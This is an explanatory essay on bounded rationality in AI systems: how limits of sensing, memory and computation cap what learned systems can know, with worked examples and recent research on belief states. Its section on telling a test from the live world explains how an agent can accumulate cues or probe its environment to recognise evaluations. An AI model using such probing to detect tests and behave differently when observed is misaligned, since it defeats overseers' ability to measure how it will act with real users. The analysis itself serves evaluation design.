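# Bounded rationality in AI systems: how limits of sensing, memory and computation shape what a learned system can know

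## What bounded rationality means for people and machines

Bounded rationality means choosing and believing as well as one's limited information, memory and computation allow. The social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, and it now covers many theories in economics, psychology, biology, philosophy and computer science. Simon had people and firms in mind, but the same limits apply to a neural network. Its inputs leave out most of the world, it can store only so much, and it has to produce an answer before it could have worked everything out.

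### The ideal and Simon's objection

Theories of choice traditionally start from a perfectly rational chooser, who has complete information about the available options, foresees what each would lead to, and can work out which is best. When outcomes are uncertain, the chooser multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results to get each option's expected utility, and picks the option with the highest.

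The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things the bettor already knows, so the theory of rational choice requires the bettor to have computed it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Better eyesight or more evidence would not help, because the bettor lacks only the calculation.

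In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) proposed replacing the classical model of choice with one that real organisms could follow. The classical model requires a person to specify every possible outcome, assign each a value, rank the values consistently and know their probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could, when a choice is at all complex. He suggested that they set an aspiration level, the threshold for a satisfactory outcome, and search until an option meets it.

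Simon's example is the sale of a house. The seller decides that 15,000 dollars is acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so a seller offered 16,000 dollars can't be sure that holding out would bring 25,000. In an appendix, Simon showed that an ideal seller would refuse any offer below the average price they could get by waiting and choosing optimally from then on. Computing that price requires almost complete knowledge of the probabilities of all future offers.

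An invented example shows how much a seller gains from knowing the probabilities of future offers. Suppose a seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and must sell on the third day if they haven't already. The third offer averages $15,000, so an ideal seller refuses anything lower on day two. A seller who reaches day two can then expect $16,000 on average, so the ideal seller refuses anything below that on day one and averages $16,500 overall. A seller who knows none of the probabilities, and takes the first offer of at least $15,000 or else the last offer, also averages $16,500.

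In a 1956 sequel in *Psychological Review*, Simon asked how simple the mechanisms of choice could be and still produce the adaptive behaviour we observe. He described organisms as "satisficing" rather than "optimizing".

### Why the environment matters as much as the chooser

The house seller did well partly by luck. If every offer were 5,000 dollars higher, the same seller would accept the first one, for an average of 20,000 dollars, while the ideal seller would average 21,500. The seller's rule and abilities have not changed, so the loss comes from a mismatch between the rule and the environment, meaning everything outside the chooser that affects its inputs or that its outputs affect. Simon expected people to roughly correct such mismatches by raising their aspiration level when satisfactory options are easy to find and lowering it when they are not.

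Simon found a more striking case in chess. Eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon cut the search to fewer than 100 by looking for a line that led to a clearly won position and then checking the opponent's replies to it. He tried only two positions, so the figure is more an illustration than a measurement. He also said explicitly that the shortcut works only if enough of the won positions in chess also look won to the player. It would not help the same player in a game where winning positions looked like any others.

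How well a chooser performs depends on its environment as well as its limits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bird that picks insects from leaves does well where insects sit on plants and badly where they fly. Sometimes a cruder method even works better. On small data sets, models that count the signs for and against an outcome commonly predict better than regressions with fitted weights, because the fitting picks up noise.

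Economists have often treated bounded rationality as ordinary optimization with extra constraints, in which the chooser still maximizes but counts the time and effort of thinking along with everything else it gives up. Simon replied that the organism does not generally know these quantities, and that working them out would also take time and effort.

### The best program a machine can run

In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, found a way around this regress. They handed the optimization to the designer. Fix a machine $M$, an environment $E$, and a utility function $U$ that scores whatever course of events results. Each program $l$ that runs on $M$ leads to some course of events in $E$ and so earns a score, $V(l, M, E)$. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest score:

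$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run. If the designer does not know which environment the program will run in, the score is an average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities.

Perfect rationality has nearly the same formula, except that the maximum runs over every conceivable way of mapping inputs to actions, whether or not any program on $M$ could deliver the actions in time. In chess, a program on a personal computer can in principle search the game to its end and return the right move, but Russell and Subramanian estimated that this may take 10⁵⁰ times too long under tournament rules, so the program would lose on the clock. If the computer has eight megabytes of program memory, or 2²⁶ bits (about 67 million), it can run any of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. Most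 of them are useless, but at least one has the best expected result under tournament conditions, though Russell and Subramanian admitted that they could not yet say which.

A designer who looks for the closest approximation to the ideal answer can choose the wrong program, because the bounded-optimal program also depends on the time available. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision procedures. One takes 2 seconds and yields an answer worth 0.2, another takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. The slowest comes closest to the ideal answer, but with a known deadline at six seconds it finishes too late to be worth anything, and the 5-second procedure is bounded-optimal. The 5-second procedure is also best if the deadline falls at random between 0 and 10 seconds. It then finishes in time in 50% of cases, for an average value of 0.25, while the slowest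 finishes in time in 30% of cases, for an average of 0.21.

Bounded optimality is also a weaker property than its name suggests. A bounded-optimal program has the best average score of any program its machine can run, but if memory is short, it may achieve that score by ignoring cases too rare to be worth storing, and it will then be wrong about them. Training a neural network is also not guaranteed to find the bounded-optimal program for its hardware.

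### Sensing, memory and computation

A limit of sensing determines which differences in the environment affect the input. Human eyes respond to light between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, so two petals that differ only in the ultraviolet look the same. A language model that receives the transcript of a telephone call gets the same words whether the caller was joking or furious. This condition, in which the inputs do not fix the state of the environment, is called partial observability.

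Memory limits what a system can retain from past inputs. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller estimated that human short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work suggests perhaps four. Long-term memory holds far more but alters what it stores. When Frederic Bartlett had British subjects retell a story from Canadian folklore at longer and longer intervals, many of them changed its canoes to boats. A neural network stores what it has learned in a limited number of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Its memory budget for a subject, the number of bits it stores about that subject, can be far smaller than the hardware's capacity.

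Limits on computation matter even when every relevant fact is available. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out that a person with only 140 independent beliefs cannot check them all for consistency. There are 2¹⁴⁰ ways for 140 beliefs to be true or false together, about 1.4 × 10⁴², and an ultra-fast supercomputer would take 20 billion years to go through them one by one. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly describes these as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.) Similarly, a chess computer that loses on the clock has the rules and the position, which determine the best move, but runs out of time to compute it.

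### How the limits differ between people and machines

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) attributes many of the distinctive features of human thought to limits on time, computation and communication. A person learns from less than a million hours of experience, with one brain of fixed capacity, and cannot copy its contents into another brain. Griffiths argues that to cope with these limits, people must learn quickly from few examples, break problems into parts, and use language and teaching.

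Machines don't have to share these limits. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the leading language model when Griffiths wrote, on over 400 billion tokens of text (words or pieces of words). A person speaking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to say that much. Engineers can also add processors and copy what one system has learned directly into another.

Different limits lead to different solutions even on the same task. A computer can solve a Rubik's cube from any position in at most 20 moves by consulting a very large table of shortest paths. The fastest human methods take around 50 moves but can be written down in a short booklet. The extra moves reduce how much the solver has to remember.

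Griffiths compares a person with a machine whose builders can still buy more of every resource. Someone relying on a finished system faces a different comparison, because the builders have already fixed most of those resources. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, notes that the large models behind current AI agents are fixed functions when they are used, and that any agent built on them remains bounded by its interfaces, permissions and computing power. He applies Simon's account directly to these agents, which cannot compute the best course over all possible futures and so settle for one that appears adequate. They must also use part of their limited resources to decide how much further thinking is worth.

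Copying a model also has a drawback. Human witnesses have had different lives and tend to miss different things, but a thousand copies of one model have the same weights, so if one cannot make a distinction, none can. Their agreement is therefore very weak evidence that they are right.

### Known uncertainty, blind spots and confident errors

A limit that leaves a system short of what it needs can have several different results, and users need to tell them apart. Russell and Subramanian illustrate their theory with a machine that reads handwritten addresses and either routes each letter to a bin or rejects it. If a smudge left a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, the sorter might assign 55% to one reading and 45% to the other, and reject the letter so that a person can look at it. This is known uncertainty, because the input leaves the answer open and the system's output reflects that. Rejecting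 the letter is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer.

Suppose the builders trained the sorter only on American handwriting. Many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke, which looks much like an American 7. The sorter does not represent the difference between the two styles, so it keeps misreading European mail. This is a blind spot, a region of the environment where a system errs because it does not represent a difference that matters.

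The sorter makes a confident error each time it sends one of those letters to the wrong bin at 98% confidence, the same score it gives its correct readings. A confident error is a single answer and can occur without a blind spot, which is a whole region of cases. A sorter with no blind spots that is right on 98 of every 100 readings it scores at 98% still misroutes the other two.

People have these limits too. Only a small part of the retina delivers fine detail, but the whole visual field seems sharp because people see detail wherever they look. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a police officer who thanks an eyewitness for identifying the culprit can make the witness more confident without making the testimony more reliable.

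### Measuring information and confidence

A **bit** is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of $N$ equally likely possibilities takes $\log_2 N$ bits. A random ten-digit telephone number therefore takes 33.2 bits, and about two million such numbers would fill the chess computer's eight megabytes.

**Entropy** is the average number of bits that one learns from seeing an outcome, and so measures how uncertain the outcome was beforehand:

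$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy measures uncertainty without accounting for computing power. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. The remote digit of π in Savage's betting example has zero entropy because mathematics fixes it, but it might as well be random to a bettor who cannot compute it. Epiplexity, a newer measure, counts the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract.

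**Kullback-Leibler divergence** is the penalty, in bits per event, for predicting with probabilities $q$ when events actually follow probabilities $p$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If it rains on half of all days and a forecaster announces a 99% chance every morning, the penalty is 2.33 bits a day. If it rains on 99% of days and the forecaster always announces 50%, the penalty is only 0.92 bits a day. Misplaced confidence is therefore penalized more than misplaced doubt, and its penalty grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty.

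**Calibration** is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated system gives 200 answers at 70% confidence, about 140 are right. If only 110 are right, the system is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Because calibration is an average, it can hide a blind spot. For example, a system might give 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and get 873 of 900 ordinary questions right, but only 27 of 100 in its blind spot. It is perfectly calibrated overall, with 900 of 1,000 answers right, but a user whose questions all fall in the blind spot will get wrong answers nearly three-quarters of the time.

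### Questions to ask of any system

Anyone judging a system can start with the input it receives. The mail sorter receives an image of the address, at some resolution, and nothing about who wrote it. They can then consider the system's memory, including how many styles of handwriting its weights can hold and whether its training examples included European ones. Finally, they can ask what it can compute from the image and its weights before the next letter arrives.

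The order matters because a later stage can seldom recover what an earlier one lost. If a sorter's camera blurs the stroke that separates a 1 from a 7, neither a faster processor nor a larger network will help. The remaining question is what the system does when its input, memory or computation falls short. For the sorter, that means checking whether the European letters end up in the reject tray or in the wrong bin with 98% confidence.

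## Checking what the system can sense

No amount of processing can restore a stroke that the mail sorter's camera has blurred. An evaluator can therefore predict some of a system's errors without running it, by working out which situations give it identical inputs.

### The error that no learner can avoid

The check has three steps. The evaluator lists the states of the world that matter to the system's users, finds the states that produce the same input, and calculates how often the best possible guess would still be wrong. The best guess for an input $x$ is whichever state $s$ most often accompanies it, so the highest accuracy that any learner can reach is

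$$\sum_x \max_s P(s, x)$$

where $P(s, x)$ is how often the state and the input occur together. The remainder is unavoidable error.

Suppose a camera watches restaurant kitchens for fire. When a grey cloud appears, it is steam 70% of the time and smoke 30% of the time, and the two look identical on camera. A system that always answers "steam" is right 70% of the time, and more training data or computing power would not improve on that. A system that matched the frequencies by randomly guessing "steam" 70% of the time and "smoke" 30% of the time would be right only 58% of the time.

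A system that reports its uncertainty accurately answers "steam" with 70% confidence. The confidence figure is useful even though the answer never changes, because it implies a 30% chance of smoke. If a missed fire is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, that chance is more than enough to justify sounding the alarm, since the threshold is about 5%.

Now suppose the builders trained the system in kitchens where nothing ever burned. Every grey cloud in its training data was steam, so it reports steam at 99% confidence. It still classifies 70% of clouds correctly, but it is wrong every time there is smoke, and it never puts the chance of smoke high enough to sound the alarm. The honest system has the same accuracy, but its Kullback-Leibler penalty is zero, compared with 1.12 bits per cloud for this one.

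Only a new source of information can reduce the unavoidable error. Suppose the owner adds a heat sensor that trips for 90% of smoke clouds and 20% of steam clouds. A system that answers "smoke" when the sensor trips and "steam" otherwise is right 83% of the time.

### Partial observability and belief states

A system can sometimes work out from a sequence of inputs what it can't tell from a single one. The standard model of this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it into artificial intelligence from operations research. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. Because the agent never sees the state itself,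 a POMDP also specifies what the agent can observe and how likely each observation is, given the action just taken and the state it led to.

What the agent can keep is a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state of the world given everything the agent has done and observed. If the agent computes it correctly, no further detail about the past would tell it anything more about the present. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the agent replaces its old belief $b$ with a new one, $b'$:

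$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o) \sum_s T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

Here $T$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of the observation in the new state. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a corridor of four squares. A star marks the third square, which is the goal, and the other three look the same. The robot moves in the intended direction 90% of the time and in the opposite direction 10%, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It starts by assigning a probability of one third to being on each unmarked square.

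The robot tries to move east. Before it looks, its probabilities of being in the four squares are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. It sees no star, which rules out the third square, and dividing the rest by their total of 0.667 gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After it tries to move east again and still sees no star, the probabilities become 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot is now probably at the east end, so it should move west, which has a 68% chance of reaching the goal, against 22% for moving east again.

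A robot without memory has to treat the three unmarked squares alike. If it always moves east and starts at the east end, it will bump into the wall nine times on average before a faulty move takes it to the goal. Memory therefore makes up for some of what the sensors miss, though even the robot with a perfect belief state has a 26% chance of being wrong about which square it is in.

The update also relies on the agent's model of the world. If the kitchen system's model gives smoke a probability of zero and includes no way for smoke to arise, the formula multiplies all later evidence by zero, so the probability of smoke stays at zero.

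### Belief states inside language models

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, without giving it a list of hidden states or a formula for updating its beliefs. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, still learn to keep belief states.

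The training data came from hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a token at each move. One of the simplest repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer who joins partway through and sees "01" knows that the next digit is random and the one after it is 0. For an observer who sees "10", the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but there is a 75% chance that the one after it is 1. The two observers have different belief states, even though they make the same prediction about the next digit.

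The main experiment used a process with three hidden states. Each belief about these states is a point in a triangle, and the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The team trained a transformer on the process and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the ideal observer's beliefs. The map's output reproduced the fractal. When the team shuffled which belief went with which input, the map placed everything at the centre of the triangle, so the method wasn't simply imposing the pattern.

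A second process had many belief states that give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The distances between beliefs inside the network closely followed the true distances, with an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.95. Differences in next-token predictions explained much less, with an R² of 0.31. The network had kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next token. The researchers could recover them only by combining all the layers, because the final layer had already dropped some.

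Later work has examined how transformers build these beliefs and whether the finding extends beyond small networks. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier tokens, as moving information within the space of beliefs. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes running side by side. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The networks ended up using about 10, even when they had room for 242.

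The networks also started by tracking the processes separately when the processes were linked, even though this made their predictions worse. They only gradually added dimensions to capture the links. A network can therefore treat two related things as independent even when its inputs reveal the connection.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six ready-made language models, the largest with about 9 billion weights. The researchers gave each language model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. Linear maps recovered the ideal beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief inside a language model with another, its predictions shifted to match, but inserting an arbitrary belief did not produce the shift.

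The researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, and the results were weaker for the smallest model. The models' answers also used less information than their internal states contained. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a method that looks only at the last three to five letters, although its activations held enough information to do better. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that the model failed to detect the difference.

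In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that observe two agents responding to each other. The networks kept a separate belief about each agent, and the researchers could change one without disturbing the other, though not for every process they tried. Their theory implies that blurring the observations can make the agents impossible to track separately, so the network may need a larger representation to predict a coarser signal.

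All of these experiments used artificial processes whose hidden states the researchers knew in advance. No one has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text. The experiments make it plausible that a language model represents uncertainty about what it cannot observe, but they don't establish that the possibilities it represents are the right ones.

### Which situations a bounded agent can tell apart

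The kitchen camera only watches, but an agent that acts can also investigate, so it may later be able to distinguish two situations that look the same now. In a March 2026 preprint, *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, Nixon sets out exactly when it cannot. The paper considers a fixed family of controllers, which are simple decision-makers with limited numbers of internal memory states and steps. Two histories of observations count as equivalent if every controller in the family would face the same probabilities of future observations after either one.

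According to the theorem, merging all equivalent histories produces a smaller model of the environment that gives every controller in the family exactly the same experience as the original. No model built from histories can do this with fewer classes, and the smallest model is unique apart from relabelling. Adding more capable controllers to the family can split a class but never merge two.

In one test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent can open a door or listen for an unreliable clue about which door the tiger is behind. Over four steps there are 31 possible histories, counting the empty one. These histories fall into 16 classes for controllers that have a clock but no other memory, and into 11 without the clock.

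The difference comes from what the controllers can do. A controller with neither a clock nor memory repeats the same action at every step, so the order of past sounds doesn't affect its future. Histories of zero, one, two and three sounds therefore fall into one, two, three and four classes. After the fourth sound there is no future left to compare, so there is only one class, which brings the total to 11. A controller with a clock can listen at some steps and open doors at others, so the timing of each sound matters, and the counts become one, two, four, eight and one, for a total of 16. Giving the controllers a second memory state instead of a clock also produced 16 classes.

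The smaller model is guaranteed to preserve the value of any goal that depends only on what the agent observes and does, such as hearing a certain sound or taking few actions, but not of goals that depend on hidden facts. For example, the usual version of the tiger problem imposes a penalty of 100 for opening the wrong door. Nixon describes his own error bound as vacuous for that goal, although the smaller model lost nothing in his tests. Most of what users want from an AI system also depends on hidden facts, such as whether there is a fire, and not just on what the camera shows.

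The method is also slow. On the ten-step tiger problem, planning with the smaller model took about 1,200 seconds, compared with about one second with the original. For now, the theorem is more useful for defining what an agent can distinguish than for calculating it in a realistic environment.

### Letters, shapes and recent events

Language models receive text as tokens, each represented by an arbitrary number. A word such as "strawberry" may be split into two or three tokens, whose numbers don't indicate its letters. Shai and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial version of this problem. Each of the 432 tokens stood for a combination of five hidden symbols, which the transformers had to infer from the patterns in which tokens occurred.

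Tokenization hides letters from the model but preserves the information needed to recover them. Two words with different spellings produce different tokens, so the unavoidable error in counting letters is zero. The model only needs to have learned how each token is spelled, which depends on its training and memory. Users can also avoid the problem by putting spaces between the letters, as Balcells and colleagues did to make each letter its own token.

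A system that reads images can permanently lose information while processing them. It usually shrinks the picture to a standard size, and an encoder then converts patches of it into lists of numbers. If a technical drawing 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to 1,000, a two-pixel gap between lines becomes half a pixel, and the system may not be able to detect whether the lines touch. Even at full size, an encoder trained to match pictures to captions may not preserve geometry that captions seldom mention. If it turns two different drawings into the same numbers, no later part of the system can distinguish them.

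Nixon proves a version of this: if his controllers cannot tell two situations apart, no further processing of the observations can distinguish them. He also tested a coarser sensor on an agent in a small grid. When he reduced its observation from one of four quadrants to north or south, the largest measured difference between any two histories fell from 0.343 to 0.167.

A camera also does not record depth. A toy car 10 centimetres long and 1 metre away fills as much of the picture as a real car 4.5 metres long and 45 metres away. The background usually shows which it is, but a close crop may not include enough background to tell.

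A model's training data ends on a certain date, and a question about the present may read the same whether or not the answer has changed since. Suppose 30 of 100 companies have replaced their chief executive since the cutoff. A model that cannot search for news or guess the successors will name at most 70 correctly. But its training data shows how often companies change chief executives, so if it has today's date, it can estimate that each answer is only about 70% likely to be current. A model that treats the cutoff as the present will give all 100 names with equal confidence, like the system trained in kitchens without fires.

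Training data also omits what nobody wrote down. Suppose mechanics examine 1,000 machines that make a certain noise, repair 100, and leave the other 900 alone because nothing is wrong. If the workshop logs only repairs, every noisy machine in the log needed repair. A model trained on the log will estimate a probability near 100% that a noisy machine needs repair, when the true figure is 10%. More entries from the same log won't correct the estimate and will push it closer to 100%.

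### Telling a test from the live world

An AI agent may also be unable to tell whether it is in a test or dealing with real people and computers. If a test gives the agent exactly the inputs that the live world would, whatever the agent does, the agent cannot recognize it as a test. Its behaviour in the test is then a good guide to its behaviour outside. But it also cannot know when its actions have real consequences. If all its training took place in simulated offices where emails reach no one, it may confidently treat a real office as another simulation.

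Most tests differ from live use in small ways, and an agent can detect these differences more reliably as it sees more inputs. Suppose some detail appears in 60% of test inputs and 40% of live inputs, and the agent is equally likely to be in either setting. From one input, it can guess the setting correctly 60% of the time. From 25 independent inputs, it can guess correctly about 85% of the time by guessing "test" if the detail appears in most of them and "live" otherwise. A test that is hard to distinguish from live use in one exchange can therefore become recognizable over a long task.

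An agent can also look for differences, for example by checking whether a web address responds. Kaelbling and colleagues do not treat information-gathering actions as a separate category, because in general every action both changes the world and reveals something about it. Whether an agent can recognize a test therefore depends on its tools, its memory and the length of the task, as well as on the test. A model that cannot recognize a test from its opening instructions might still recognize it when given a web browser and a day to work. An agent may also fail to notice a difference that is visible to it. Finding the differences a system overlooks takes further tests, which are covered in "Finding blind spots and measuring confidence".

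### Whether anyone can list what is there

The procedure starts with a list of states that someone has to write. Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016), in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, object to this step in the work of Simon and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They argue that a scientist who says a person's view of the world falls short must claim to see what is really there. They say theories of bounded rationality reject the all-knowing decision-maker of economics but introduce an all-seeing observer, usually the scientist.

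They also hold that what an animal perceives depends on what kind of animal it is, and that perception does not copy part of an objective scene the way a camera does. Each species lives in its own *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the surroundings as an organism experiences them. On this view, every description of the environment depends on some perceiver, so none can serve as the standard for judging a perceiver.

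Felin and colleagues' best examples are visual illusions. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal horizontal lines lie across a picture of railway tracks running into the distance, and most people judge the upper line to be longer. Psychologists often treat this as an error. Felin and colleagues reply that the lines are equal on the paper, but the upper one would be longer if both were part of the scene. People who choose it are answering a reasonable question about the scene, and are wrong only if the experimenter insists on asking about the lines as drawn.

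The objection rules out any claim to have listed everything in an environment. The procedure needs only the distinctions that matter for some purpose and a way to check them without using the system under test. Restaurant owners, for example, care whether a cloud is steam or smoke, and a firefighter who walks into the kitchen can find out. The firefighter's senses are also limited, but they differ from the camera's and are enough to show that the camera gives the same picture in two cases that call for different actions. The 30% error depends on that purpose and on how often smoke occurs in those kitchens. An owner who only wants to know when to turn on the extractor fan could treat both clouds as one state, and the error would disappear.

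This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If the owner and the firefighter have never thought of leaking refrigerant, it won't be on the list, and the calculated error will be too low. Nixon's theorem doesn't solve this problem either, because although it defines sameness from the agent's point of view, as Felin and colleagues would want, it starts from hidden states that the modeller has listed. The calculated unavoidable error is therefore best read as a minimum that may rise whenever someone finds a missing case.

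The objection is harder to answer when there is no independent check. A company that uses a model to grade essays can compare its marks with those of human graders, but if the graders disagree about what makes an essay good, there may be no fact beyond their opinions for the model to miss. The company can still use the procedure to find essays that the model marks the same but a particular grader would mark differently. Whether that counts as a limit of the model depends on whether anyone has reason to defer to that grader.

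## Calculating what a limited memory can learn from experience

A system can receive all the information it needs and still fail to learn from it, because it has to store what it has seen until it can use it. With too little memory, its error rate can stay above a fixed minimum however much data it receives, or it may need more examples than anyone could supply.

### Telling two coins apart

Suppose a program watches coin tosses and has to guess whether the coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. Both are equally likely beforehand. If the program counts heads and tails, its error rate falls towards zero as the tosses go on, but storing the counts takes more and more memory.

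Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, calculated how well a program can do with a fixed number of memory states, $m$. After each toss, the program stays in its current state or moves to another, following a rule that may use random numbers but never changes. Each state comes with a fixed guess. If one coin lands heads with probability $p$ (more than half) and the other with probability $1-p$, the long-run error rate cannot fall below

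$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{m-1}}$$

For the 60% and 40% coins, the minimum error rate is 40% with two memory states, 22.9% with four and 5.5% with eight. A million more tosses would not lower any of these figures. With two states, the program can do no better than guess from the last toss alone.

The minimum exists because a single toss is weak evidence. Heads is 1.5 times as likely from the coin that favours heads as from the coin that favours tails, and the reverse holds for tails. The program's memory state is also evidence about the coin. If the program spends 30% of its time in some state when the coin favours heads and 10% when it favours tails, finding it in that state favours the heads coin by 3 to 1.

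*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) sets out the proof. It first orders the states from the one that most favours tails to the one that most favours heads. In the long run, the program must cross between two neighbouring states equally often in each direction. If it moves up on heads and down on tails, it spends 1.5 times as long in the upper state as in the lower when the coin favours heads, and 1.5 times as long in the lower when the coin favours tails. The evidence therefore changes by a factor of at most 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, from one state to the next.

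Four states have three steps between them, so the odds at the two ends differ by a factor of at most 2.25³, or about 11.4. Splitting this factor equally between the two ends gives odds of 3.375 to 1 for the heads coin at one end and for the tails coin at the other. A guess at those odds is wrong 22.9% of the time.

When the coins are not equally likely beforehand, the minimum becomes

$$\frac{2\sqrt{\pi_0 \pi_1 \gamma^{m-1}} - 1}{\gamma^{m-1} - 1}$$

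where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the coins' prior probabilities and $\gamma$ is the factor of 2.25. The formula applies only if $\gamma^{m-1}$ is at least as large as the prior odds. Suppose the heads coin is nine times as likely as the other. Two or three memory states cannot gather enough evidence to overturn odds of 9 to 1, so the best program ignores the tosses, always guesses the heads coin and is wrong 10% of the time. A fourth state only brings the error down to 9.9%.

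### Why the best rule seldom leaves its end states

The obvious four-state program is a counter that moves up one state on heads and down one on tails, and stays put when it can't go any further. This counter is wrong 30.8% of the time, no better than the best three-state program. It spends too much time in the two middle states, where the evidence is weak.

Hellman and Cover's solution is to make the end states hard to leave. When the counter is at the heads end and the coin lands tails, the program moves the counter only with some small probability. If that probability is 10%, the error drops to 24.2%, and at 1% it drops to 23.0%. Smaller probabilities bring the error arbitrarily close to 22.9%, but it never reaches that value. At zero, the counter would stay at whichever end it reached first, and the average error would rise to 36.8%.

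The program arrives at the ends just as rarely as it leaves them, because it has to leave an end before it can arrive at one again. But in the middle states it moves at every toss, so the rule doesn't make arriving difficult. When some observations are more informative than others, the rule responds only to the most informative ones.

The drawback is that the program corrects its mistakes slowly. With a 1% chance of moving, a program at the wrong end stays there for an average of 167 tosses, and when it leaves, it is slightly more likely to return than to reach the other end. Getting to the right end takes about 350 tosses on average. To an observer, the program would appear to ignore a long stretch of contrary evidence, although no four-state rule does appreciably better in the long run. Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, argues that optimal rules of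 this type account for several human habits, including confirmation bias and the tendency to stick with a belief.

The minimum error holds only if the program has no clock. Berg and colleagues explain that a program that knows how many tosses have passed can bring its error to zero with only three memory states. An earlier version with four states looks for unbroken runs of heads and of tails in longer and longer blocks of tosses, until the wrong coin almost never produces a run long enough to change the guess. But a clock also uses memory, and counting to a million takes 20 bits, while a program with no clock can get its error down to about 0.2% with four bits (16 states).

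Extra memory can make up for a lack of random numbers. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) showed that for any number of memory states, there are problems on which every program of that size without random numbers does hardly better than guessing, while a two-state program with them is almost always right. But *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) proved that on any given problem, a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the lack of random numbers, whatever the memory size. The two results are compatible because the number of extra bits depends on the problem.

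Four bits is a negligible amount of memory on a modern computer, so memory never prevents a system from answering one easy question. A system needs more memory when the difference is subtle or there are many questions. If one coin lands heads 51% of the time and the other 49%, a memory with eight states leaves an error of 43%, and reducing it to 5.5% takes 72 states. A system must also divide its memory among everything it tracks. The next section estimates how much a neural network's weights can hold.

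### When a small memory needs impossibly many examples

A program with too few states for the coin problem can never reduce its error below a certain level. In other problems, a program with little memory can find the exact answer, but only after an extremely long time.

Suppose a learner has to work out a secret string of $n$ zeros and ones, chosen at random. Each example consists of a random set of positions in the string and the parity of the digits there, meaning whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. If the string is 1011, an example with the first and third positions comes with the answer "even".

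A learner with plenty of memory can store slightly more than $n$ examples and solve them like simultaneous equations. For a string of 1,000 digits, that takes about a million bits of memory, or 125 kilobytes. A learner with little memory can try every possible string in turn, testing each on fresh examples until one keeps passing. This takes only slightly more than 1,000 bits of memory, but the learner may have to try as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings.

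Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that there is no gradual trade-off between these methods, in which somewhat more memory would save somewhat more time. Any learner with less than $n^2/25$ bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with $n$. More exactly, for any constant $c$ below 1/20 there is a positive $\alpha$ such that a learner with at most $cn^2$ bits and at most $2^{\alpha n}$ examples finds the string with probability no more than about $2^{-\alpha n}$.

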